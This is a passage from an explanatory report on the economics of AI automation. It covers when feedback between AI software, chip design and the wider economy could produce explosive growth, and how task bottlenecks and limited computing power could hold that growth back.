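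Some growth theories include such a limit. In these theories, growth has stayed steady despite a rising number of researchers because adding more soon stops helping. Both λ and β would then be close to zero. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom and colleagues' data cannot rule this out, since the data show only the ratio of the two. Automating research would raise growth to a ceiling, and growth would explode only if better technology kept raising it quickly enough.

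The equation also includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to AI research today. Ho and Whitfill argue that accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r, because greater intelligence may be worth much more than greater numbers, but intelligence may also have risen much more slowly than efficiency.

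Ho and Whitfill think experiments could now teach researchers more than further analysis of the same historical data. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Other experiments could measure how much progress comes from better training data, and test whether methods that work in small systems also work in large ones. The last test would require enough computing power to train a leading model, which few organisations have.

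## Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

A software explosion would run on a fixed set of chips. But AI can also help people design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when these feedback loops would together make growth explosive. Their model is the closest economists have come to a formal theory of a general-purpose technology that improves its own complements.

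### Two technologies that help each other

Suppose there are only two technologies, software (S) and chip quality (H), and the number of human researchers is constant. Better chips speed up research on software, and better software speeds up research on chips:

growth of S = H^φ_S / S^β_S

growth of H = S^φ_H / H^β_H

As before, β_S and β_H describe how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new exponents, φ_S and φ_H, measure spillovers between the two technologies. Software research speeds up by φ_S percent when chips improve by 1%, and chip research speeds up by φ_H percent when software improves by 1%.

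Without spillovers, both growth rates would fall toward zero. With them, the growth rate of software rises as long as

φ_S × growth of H > β_S × growth of S

and the growth rate of chip quality rises as long as

φ_H × growth of S > β_H × growth of H

Multiplying the two inequalities cancels the growth rates and leaves

β_S·β_H < φ_S·φ_H

Growth is explosive if the spillovers are strong enough to outweigh the combined diminishing returns in the two technologies. It can be explosive even when returns diminish rapidly in one technology, as long as they diminish slowly enough in the other.

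For example, suppose β_S is 1, β_H is 0.2, and both spillovers are 0.5. The product of the spillovers is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so growth explodes, but very slowly. Software's growth rate settles at a little under half that of chips, and each doubling of chip quality raises both growth rates by only 2.3%. If the first doubling takes two years, both growth rates become infinite in the equations after about 88 years. If the spillovers were 0.4 instead, their product would be 0.16, and both growth rates would gradually fall.

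### The general rule

With more than two technologies, Davidson and colleagues put the links between them into a matrix, or table of numbers. One way to fill it in is to divide each spillover by the β of the technology that receives it. Each entry is then the percentage by which one technology eventually rises when another improves by 1%. For the example above, the matrix is:

| | When software improves by 1% | When chips improve by 1% |
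|---|---|---|
| Software eventually rises by | 0% | 0.5% |
| Chip quality eventually rises by | 2.5% | 0% |

A 1% improvement in software raises chip quality by 2.5%, which in turn raises software by 1.25%. Each trip around this loop makes the improvement a quarter larger. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is the factor by which improvements grow at each step, if they start in the right proportions. Growth explodes when this eigenvalue is greater than 1. Here it is about 1.12, the square root of 1.25, because each loop takes two steps.

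The zeros in the table mean that neither technology helps with research on itself. If AI does some of the research on its own software, the top left entry becomes positive and the eigenvalue rises.

Under this rule, several technologies can produce explosive growth together even if none could alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI research organisations. If they share their improvements, progress across the group can become self-amplifying even when no single member's research is.

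### Adding up the loops

Davidson and colleagues apply the rule to an economy with four kinds of work: software research, chip research, research on everything else, and the production of goods and services. AI does a fraction of the tasks in each, which are f_S, f_H, f_A and f_Y. The total amount of work AI can do, or AI labour, depends on how good the software is, how good the chips are and how many chips there are. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, then

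growth of AI labour = growth of software + growth of chip quality + growth of output

Suppose AI labour rises by 1 per cent. AI does a fraction f_S of software research, so that research input rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually rises by f_S·r_S per cent. In the same way, chip quality rises by f_H·r_H per cent.

AI raises output in two ways. Its part in general research improves other technology by f_A·r_A per cent. Output rises by more than this, because some of the extra output goes into new buildings and machines, which raise output further. Dividing f_A·r_A by labour's share of output, 1−α, accounts for this. AI also works directly in production, which raises output by another f_Y per cent once the new buildings and machines are in place.

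If these effects add up to more than 1%, the original rise in AI labour leads to an even larger one, and growth explodes. The condition is

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

In a shorter article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues express the same idea in terms of money. Growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately produces more than a dollar of output.

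If AI does no software or chip research, this condition reduces to the one-sector model's condition for an economy where people did all the research before AI, because only f_Y + f_A·r_A/(1−α) remains.

### How much automation growth needs

Using existing estimates of the returns to research, Davidson and colleagues set r_S at 1 and r_H at 5. With an r_A of 0.32 and labour receiving 60% of output, the condition becomes

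f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

One percentage point of automation in chip research therefore counts as much as five points in production or more than nine points in general research. The table shows how much AI would have to automate in different cases. The rows for production, general research, and everything except chip research follow from the same formula.

| Where AI does some of the work | Share of tasks at the threshold |
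|---|---|
| All four kinds of work | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Everything except chip research | 40% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Production only | 100% |
| General research only | not enough even at 100% |

In the one-sector model, the threshold is reached when AI does about 64% of all tasks. The threshold falls to 13% mostly because of chip research, where progress has been fast compared with the growth in research effort.

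Growth also speeds up below the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating only another five percentage points would make growth explosive. Similarly, in the earlier loop between users and producers, the total rise in technology grew steeply as a·b approached 1.

AI could have such a large effect while people still do 87% of the work partly because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1, so the tasks people still do don't cap the total. If AI does 13% of the tasks and the amount of AI labour rises 1,000-fold, the combined output of all tasks rises about 2.5-fold, even if people do no more than before. The 13% covers only tasks that AI takes over completely, so people using AI for 13% of their work would not be enough.

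### When software is enough

If r_S is 1, fully automating software research puts the economy exactly at the threshold for explosive growth, and any automation elsewhere would push it past that threshold.

Small changes in r_S therefore have a large effect on how much software research AI has to do for software alone to cause an explosion. The required share is 83% if r_S is 1.2 and 56% if r_S is 1.8. If r_S is below 1, software alone cannot cause an explosion, even if AI does all the research.

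The exact value of r_S matters less once the other loops are included. If r_S is 0.96, as Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI suggest, fully automating software research would fall slightly short of producing explosive growth, but also automating less than 1% of chip research would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing power would reduce r_S to 0.32, and AI would then also have to do about 14% of chip research. This correction is probably too large here, because computing power grows in this model, but the result shows how better chips could make explosive growth possible when software research alone could not.

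Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also adds up the loops. It is partly an early version of this model, since it draws on mathematics that Halperin and Houlden, two of the model's four authors, were then developing. It considers what would happen once AI did all the work in each loop, and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loops that AI has taken over | Forethought's estimate of the chance that progress accelerates |
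|---|---|
| Software only | 50% |
| Chip technology only | 65% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| Chip production only | 80% |
| All three | 90% |

Chip production scores highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This alone would put the loop at the threshold, and any improvement in the robots would push it past. The percentages are rough judgements, and they would tend to be wrong in the same direction. For example, Forethought notes that all the loops would be weaker if greater intelligence helped little with research.

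### How much depends on the figure for chips

The next table shows how the thresholds change if r_H is lower than 5, keeping the other values the same.

| r_H | Share of tasks needed, all four kinds of work | Share needed, chip research only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |

Forethought gives several reasons to adjust r. If human thinking makes up about 60% of the inputs to chip research, and equipment and materials the rest, automating the thinking alone would give an r of about 3. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which could roughly double r. It should then fall to perhaps 4 as researchers use up the easier improvements. Some experts think current chipmaking methods are close to their physical limits, which would lower r further.

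Recent data show no slowdown yet. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, compared with the 37% a year that Davidson and colleagues used. But this does not show that r_H is higher than 5, because spending on chips and chip research has also grown very quickly. The gains were also uneven, with performance per dollar hardly changing until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

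### Chips that AI helps to design

AI already contributes to chip research, so this loop exists outside the model. In 2020, Google researchers introduced a system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put the components of a chip. This is difficult because the components are wired together, so moving one affects many others. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that the system treats the task as a game. It starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a final reward based on the layout's quality. It practises on parts of earlier chips before working on a new one.

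AlphaChip produces a chip layout in hours, whereas engineers need weeks or months. Google has used its layouts in every generation of its AI chips (TPUs) since 2020, and AlphaChip has laid out a larger part of each new generation. Google trains and runs its AI models on these chips, so AI is helping to design the hardware that AI runs on. According to daily.dev, AlphaEvolve, a newer Google system that writes and improves computer code, has since optimised circuits for the next generation of TPUs. Google has revealed little about the changes AlphaEvolve made, so it is unclear how much the system contributed.

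OpenAI has done something similar with its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models sped up parts of the work, and that the companies took nine months to go from the first design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Such a chip usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware.

However, the comparison overstates what AI achieved. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories to test the chip, put the time from hiring the first team members to tape-out at about 16 months, only slightly faster than the usual range. Broadcom also reuses parts of earlier designs, which would have saved time even without AI.

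Jalapeño's role in the loop is also limited. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) explains that OpenAI designed the chip to run models, not train them, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for training. But the capacity to run models determines how many AI systems can do research at once. A cheap chip for running models would therefore increase AI labour even if it were never used for training.

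Some newer projects give AI a larger role. One startup used AI agents to design a new kind of processor, called Frostbite. *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that people chose 25 programs to judge it and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. In tests before manufacturing, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor. On the 15 programs not used for tuning, the advantage fell to 3.83 times, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). Most of the gain therefore carried over to unfamiliar programs, but a simple processor is easy to beat, and nobody has yet tested a manufactured Frostbite chip.

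Investors also expect more from this loop. Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to cut chip design time from years to weeks. *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* (Peddie) reports that the company had raised $335 million by January 2026, with fewer than ten employees. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has a new chip team of 15 people who use Claude for design work.

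These examples show that f_H is above zero but not how large it is, because speeding up a step in chip design does not mean that AI has taken over the same share of all chip research. The r_H of 5 also reflects work at companies that make chips and chip-making equipment, much of which involves building and testing physical machines. AI could lay out every chip and still do much less than 20% of this research.

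The loop itself is old. As Chan and colleagues point out, better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. This did not cause explosive growth, presumably because engineers still had to do most of the work. AI makes a difference in the model only if it can take over enough of that work.

### How soon growth would explode

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how long their equations would take to reach infinity. In the fastest case below, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three kinds of work. The middle column shows the left side of the explosion condition.

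| What AI does | Sum (threshold is 1) | Years until the equations reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | about 16 |

Growth explodes sooner in the first case than in the second, even though the first has a lower sum. The sum determines whether growth explodes, but the date also depends on how quickly each part of the economy improves to begin with. The first case is probably faster because software has been improving much faster than chips or the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues note that reaching infinity could take many decades when the sum is only just above 1.

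The dates are much less reliable than the thresholds because all the automation in the simulation arrives at once. In practice, AI would take over tasks gradually, which would delay the early gains, but its share of the work could also keep rising beyond 5% or 20%.

The investment rates in the simulation are also unrealistic. They affect how quickly new chips and AI researchers arrive, but not the threshold, because a constant share of spending drops out of the condition. Software research input in the simulation grows by 110% a year, in line with the recent boom, which would increase it more than 40-fold in five years. AI developers could hardly sustain this by hiring people and buying chips, so if AI did not take over the growth quickly enough, an explosion would come later than in the simulation.

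Like the thresholds, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year result as an "illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration". It is useful for comparing the loops but is not a forecast.

### The time each round takes

The equations also assume that improvements take effect continuously, so that a slightly better chip design immediately leads to slightly more AI labour, which immediately improves the next design. Real chips come in generations. Engineers have to finish each design, a factory has to make the chips, and somebody has to install them. The largest data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

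Ord shows that these delays can prevent technology from reaching infinity in finite time. He defines a feedback loop's generation time as the time one round takes. If this time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round brings a finite improvement, so the total improvement over that period is also finite, however large the individual improvements become.

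He uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI could do all the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then work twice as fast and finish the next in one year. The following doublings would take six months, three months and so on, and computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than six months, because factories need that long to make new chips. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles every six months, which is very fast but ordinary exponential growth. If each round brought a larger improvement than the one before, growth could keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity.

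Delays affect chips much more than software. AI researchers could improve some software in days or hours, for example by changing how a model uses the tools around it, but every new chip has to be manufactured. The figure of 5 for chip research measures how much chips eventually improve in response to more research, not how soon. In an explosion, software might go through many rounds of improvement before the first better chips were ready, so the chip loop might take effect last even though it has the highest returns.

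### More AI workers or better ones?

In the model, better software increases the amount of AI labour but doesn't change the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two kinds of progress. It defines efficiency as the amount of research that AI does with each unit of computing power, and capability as the share of AI research tasks that it can do.

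Treating all progress as efficiency can make an explosion seem too easy, because it assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can match a better one. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would be of little use in AI research today. The same assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on some of OpenAI's early language models.

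But holding capability fixed can also make an explosion seem harder to reach than it is. If better software raised f_S, f_H and the other shares, each improvement would strengthen all the feedback loops. An economy that started below the 13% threshold could then cross it without additional effort from human researchers. A complete model would have to include both effects, and nobody yet has good measurements of how quickly one kind of progress leads to the other.

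Economists estimate the values of r mostly from periods of fairly steady growth, so the estimates may not hold when research input changes suddenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a later model of AI research, lists measuring returns to research outside steady growth as an open problem.

### Back to producers and users

Davidson and colleagues' model has the same circular structure as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's. In both, the loop's strength depends on the product of the responses along it. The product a·b in the two-equation illustration corresponds to (φ_S/β_S) × (φ_H/β_H) for software and chips, and both have a critical value of 1.

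The two models differ when the product of the responses exceeds 1. In the earlier model, the responses a and b were measured in units, so a product slightly above 1 gave exponential growth if each round took equally long. In the newer model, the responses are measured in percentages, so a 1% improvement is larger in absolute terms as the technology advances, and growth can become explosive.

The models also differ in why progress on one side leads to progress on the other. In the older model, it makes inventing more profitable for the other side. In the newer one, it makes inventing faster, and the economy puts a fixed share of its resources into each activity whether or not the result is worth the cost. Davidson and colleagues can therefore calculate how fast technology could improve with a given effort, but not whether companies would make that effort.

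The economic loop is closer to the older theory. OpenAI describes a cycle in which cheaper computing leads to better models and products, which attract more customers, whose payments cover the next generation of chips. Users reward the producer in the same way in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. The vertical externality applies here too, because OpenAI collects only part of what its systems are worth to its customers.

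AI developers can avoid part of this problem by designing their own chips, which gives them the same advantage as the merged firm in the earlier example. Google already does this, and OpenAI is working on its second generation of chips. But according to Axios, OpenAI has no plans to sell its Jalapeño chip because it needs the entire supply itself. Other developers and users will therefore benefit only indirectly, through OpenAI's products or through ideas that spread. The network condition depends on improvements in one place reaching research elsewhere, so keeping them inside one company could strengthen the loop for that company but weaken it for the industry.

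The newer model also leaves out much of what made earlier general-purpose technologies slow. It combines all the industries that use AI into a single production sector, where AI immediately takes over a given share of the tasks. The model therefore omits delays such as factories rearranging their machines or hospitals waiting for approval. These delays would weaken the economic loop most, because output has to rise before it can pay for more chips. Software and chip research depend less on changes in the rest of the economy, as long as investors will fund them in advance.

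## Bottlenecks: how slow tasks hold back fast ones

The low thresholds for explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues find depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, being exactly 1. If θ is lower, each addition to AI labour brings less than the one before. They cover this case in an extension of their model.

Let C be the amount of AI labour, L the amount of human labour, and f the share of tasks that AI does. Each AI task then gets C/f units of labour, and each human task gets L/(1−f). Effective labour, E, combines all the tasks:

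E = [f·(C/f)^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)·(L/(1−f))^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

The elasticity of effective labour to AI, η, is the percentage by which E rises when AI labour rises by 1%. It works out as

η = 1 / (1 + x^(1/θ) · (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ))

where x = (1−f)/f is the ratio of human tasks to AI tasks. If θ is 1, η equals f however much AI labour there is, as in the model without bottlenecks. If θ is below 1, η falls as AI labour grows.

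Suppose θ is 0.5 and AI does half of all tasks. Then x is 1, and η is 1/(1 + C/L). The last column of the table shows the share of tasks AI would have to do to keep η at 0.5.

| AI labour relative to human labour (C/L) | η if AI does half of all tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep η at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.97 |

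With AI's share of tasks stuck at half, a hundredfold increase in AI labour does not even double effective labour.

In the condition for explosive growth, η takes the place of the automation share. If AI does half of the tasks in all four kinds of work, and θ and C/L are the same in each, the sum that has to exceed 1 is 3.8 when AI labour equals human labour. It falls to 0.7 when there is ten times as much AI labour. An economy could therefore pass the threshold easily, accelerate for a while, and then drop back below it because AI labour grew faster than the range of tasks it could do.

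### How fast automation has to go

For η to stay constant, x has to fall quickly enough to offset the rise in C/L. The formula for η gives the necessary speed:

rate at which x falls = (1−θ) × growth of C/L

Suppose AI labour doubles every ten months, as the world's stock of Nvidia chips was doing in early 2026, while human labour stays the same. The ratio of human tasks to AI tasks then has to halve every 20 months if θ is 0.5, and every 14 months if θ is 0.3. If feedback makes AI labour grow ever faster, automation has to keep speeding up too.

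If there is a task that AI can never do, automation eventually cannot hold η steady, because x cannot fall below a certain level, though this may take a long time to matter. If 1% of tasks always stay human and θ is 0.5, automation can keep η at 0.5 until there is almost 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour. If the two start equal and the ratio of AI to human labour doubles every ten months, this would take 11 years. After that, η falls towards zero. Some tasks, such as checking what AI does, might stay human because people want them to.

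### The ceiling on unlimited AI

If a share s of tasks stays human and AI labour grows without limit, the AI term in the formula for E shrinks to zero, because its exponent is negative when θ is below 1. What remains is

E = [s·(L/s)^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1)) = L · s^(−1/(1−θ))

Without AI, the same people would have to do all the tasks, and E would equal L. Unlimited AI therefore multiplies effective labour by at most s^(−1/(1−θ)).

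| Share of tasks that stays human | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 100 times | about 2,200 times |
| 1% | 720 times | 10,000 times | about 4.6 million times |

In the earlier example of two equally important tasks with an elasticity of one half, doing one of them infinitely fast only doubled output. Here output can at most quadruple, because the people who did the automated task move to the other one. The gain is smaller if they are less good at that task.

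The ceiling rules out infinite growth, but it can be very high. An economy with 100 times as much effective labour would be very different from today's, even if a tenth of its tasks still held it back. How much bottlenecks matter in the next few decades therefore depends mainly on how low θ is and how quickly s falls.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. Their model also consists of tasks that either people or machines can do, with θ set to 0.3. They take output, wages and returns on capital from official statistics. No statistics exist on how many tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years.

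By this measure, machines did about 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The ratio of human tasks to machine tasks took about 23 years to halve, far longer than 14 or 20 months. But automation can go much faster in a single field, as it did in Anthropic's research during 2026.

Jones and Tonetti find that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at the moment of the change. Firms make the switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at first they save nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti express this as

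productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. In private business from 1950 to 2023, it was at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Baseline growth, which covers people's own improvement and everything else, was at most −0.1% a year. Multiplying the lead by capital's average share of income, 35%, and adding baseline growth gives the actual productivity growth of about 1.2% a year.

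Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become so good at the third of tasks they already did that those tasks would have cost almost nothing, and capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero instead of rising to 42%. Better machines would then have made hardly any difference, because human tasks would have accounted for almost all costs.

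The figure is lower for single industries, where the freeze mostly starts in 1987 and its effects have less time to build up. It is 57% for motor vehicles, 50% for both retail trade and software, and 20% for computers.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation in private business was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum for the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, which leaves little support for the argument that automation drove growth. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. The choice of θ matters less. Freezing automation would still have removed at least 57% of growth with θ at 0.1, and would have made productivity fall with θ at 0.5.

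### How low is θ?

Jones and Tonetti base their θ of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of these studies found an elasticity of about 0.3, and recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on θ because firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

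If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should spend a growing share of their income on computers as computing gets cheaper. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though chips have become far more powerful. This is good evidence that computing and other inputs were poor substitutes in the past. It is weaker evidence about AI, which may be able to take over the other tasks instead of just making computing cheaper.

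Aghion and colleagues connect this pattern to "cost disease", the economist William Baumol's term for the way slow-improving services take up a growing share of spending. The same effect can help workers whose jobs AI only partly automates. Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of radiologists in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

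### What free software or free thinking would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much total output would rise if some group of tasks suddenly became unlimited and free. If that group now accounts for a share c of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−c))^(θ/(1−θ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if θ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if θ is 0.3. Cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all labour, accounts for about a third of the economy. Making all cognitive work unlimited and free would raise output by only about 19% if θ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that result if θ is 0.2.

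These numbers are small partly because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. Many would be worse at those jobs, but businesses would also build more machines as output grew. The formula also leaves out any better machines that AI might invent for the remaining tasks.

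### Slow and fast projections

To include invention, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which better machines speed up research, and research improves machines and increases automation. Their value for r is one third, in line with the American data. They run the model at two speeds.

| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
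| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The January draft put this at 19%, so the estimates are still changing. In the fast case, modeled income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a similar fast case in Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

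Jones and Tonetti model each speed of automation twice, once with all tasks eventually automated and once with 3% of them never automated. In the slow case, the two results show no visible difference for 75 years. So if automation continues at its historical pace, whether some tasks can never be automated matters little for growth over the next few decades.

Neither projection includes a sudden jump in what machines can do. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that AI able to learn many kinds of task has broken the historical trend, and that the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show it. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Weak links would remain, but in things like energy instead of human labour.

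This disagreement is mostly about how quickly the human share of tasks will shrink. If people still do 19% of tasks and machines take over 2% of the remaining ones each year, as in the past, the human share will take more than 65 years to fall to 5%. At 10% a year, it would take about 13 years. Bayesian Investor's main evidence for a faster pace is that AI can complete ever longer tasks on a computer. Extending this trend to physical work is a guess, since language models still control robots unreliably. But Jones and Tonetti's fast case is not an upper limit, since it just applies what happened in one industry between 1987 and 2017 to the whole economy.

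Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but they may bring some dangers sooner. Charles Jones notes that damaging a single link can cause great harm. A business needs good design, manufacturing and sales to succeed, but someone who uses AI to break into a bank or a virology laboratory needs to find only one weakness.

### Weak links in research

Slow tasks hold back research too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Ben Jones (2025) considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines of all kinds, from microscopes to AI. He takes up a question from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about how much different tasks would benefit from greater intelligence and what else would then become the limit.

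Ben Jones finds that when machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, research speeds up by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of spending, research gets 0.2% faster. As machines improve, laboratories need to spend a smaller share of their budgets on them, so each further 1% improvement speeds up research by less.

Let k be how many times more research an AI system produces per dollar than a person does, on the tasks that AI can do. In the notation used here, Ben Jones's model gives the laboratory's speed, relative to one with only human researchers, as

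speed = [f·k^(θ−1) + (1−f)]^(−1/(1−θ))

The table shows the results for θ of 0.5.

| Share of research tasks AI does | AI produces 10 times more per dollar | 100 times more | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times as fast | 3.3 | 4 |
| 75% | 4.2 | 9.5 | 16 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

If a laboratory's AI already does half the research tasks at a hundredth of the original cost, making it infinitely good at those tasks speeds up research by only another 21%. Extending it to three quarters of the tasks at that same low cost makes research almost three times as fast. An AI system that wins every mathematics competition may therefore speed up a field less than a weaker system that can also order supplies and run the equipment.

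Research and development is only about 3% of the economy, and its results have to be used in production before they raise output. Ben Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks can hold back both the research and the use of its results.

### Experiments, patients and permissions

Ben Jones describes the steps in designing a cancer drug. Researchers identify a mutation that causes cancer and work out the structure of the protein it affects. They then use tools such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers to study how the protein behaves in cells. Next, they look for a compound that blocks the protein without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold can predict the protein's structure in a fraction of the time it used to take, but most of the other steps involve slow physical experiments.

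Even desk research can have slow steps. An economist who wants to use confidential US government records has to get approval from the Census Bureau, work through a secure data centre, and have the results cleared before publishing them. AI could write all the code in minutes, but the economist would still have to wait for each of these steps.

Better thinking can make up for some experiments, however. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials works. If AI chose candidates so well that three in ten worked, the same number of trials would produce three times as many working drugs, although each trial would take as long as before. This approach could increase the number of working drugs at most tenfold, if every trial succeeded. To go further, researchers would have to make the trials shorter or cheaper.

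How much this helps varies between fields. Ben Jones and his co-authors estimated a 15-fold gain for computer science and a fourfold gain for chemistry and biology. In the ceiling formula with θ at 0.5, those gains correspond to people keeping about a quarter of the tasks in computer science and half in chemistry and biology.

Faster medical research could also matter more than its effect on output suggests. Conversable Economist points out that people might value several more decades of healthy life more than any extra growth.

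### Is computing power the weak link in AI research?

AI research needs computing power for experiments, though it doesn't need patients or test tubes. That computing power would not grow in a software explosion on a fixed set of chips.

OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries in 2024. If this spending reflects how much each contributes to research, Jones and Tonetti's formula for unlimited free tasks also applies to unlimited AI researchers. Without more computing power, they could raise research input by at most a factor of 1.7^(θ/(1−θ)), where 1.7 is total spending divided by spending on computing.

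| θ between researchers and computing power | Largest possible rise in research input |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 119 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If θ is below 1, research input reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so software growth must eventually slow. An r above 1 is then not enough for explosive growth. But the exact value of θ still matters a great deal, because the speed-up is barely noticeable at 0.5 and dramatic at 0.9.

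The choices of AI companies provide some evidence. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that responds by using far more computing per researcher is presumably substituting computing for researchers. This method gives a θ of about 2.6 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. That would mean computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

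The same data give almost the opposite answer if researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, rather than computing power as such. These experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. Measured this way, θ is about −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other at all.

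For example, suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company seems very willing to replace researchers with computing, and θ comes out at 2. But suppose the leading models also need 100 times as much computing as before. The company can then run only the same number of full-size experiments per researcher as it did at the start. That ratio hasn't changed even though each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages, so θ comes out at 0.

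The second version is more plausible in one respect, because methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones. But it is more vulnerable to gaps in the data. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so the estimate assumes that this is always the same multiple of what they use to train their models. This is close to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and if that number did change, the result could be badly wrong. Many of the wage and staff figures are also guesses.

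Both versions also assume that companies freely choose the cheapest mix of researchers and computing. A fast-growing company may want more researchers than it can find and train, and it may get computing power through a deal with an investor instead of at the market price. It may also buy chips for future products. Its spending would then be weak evidence of how well researchers and computing replace each other.

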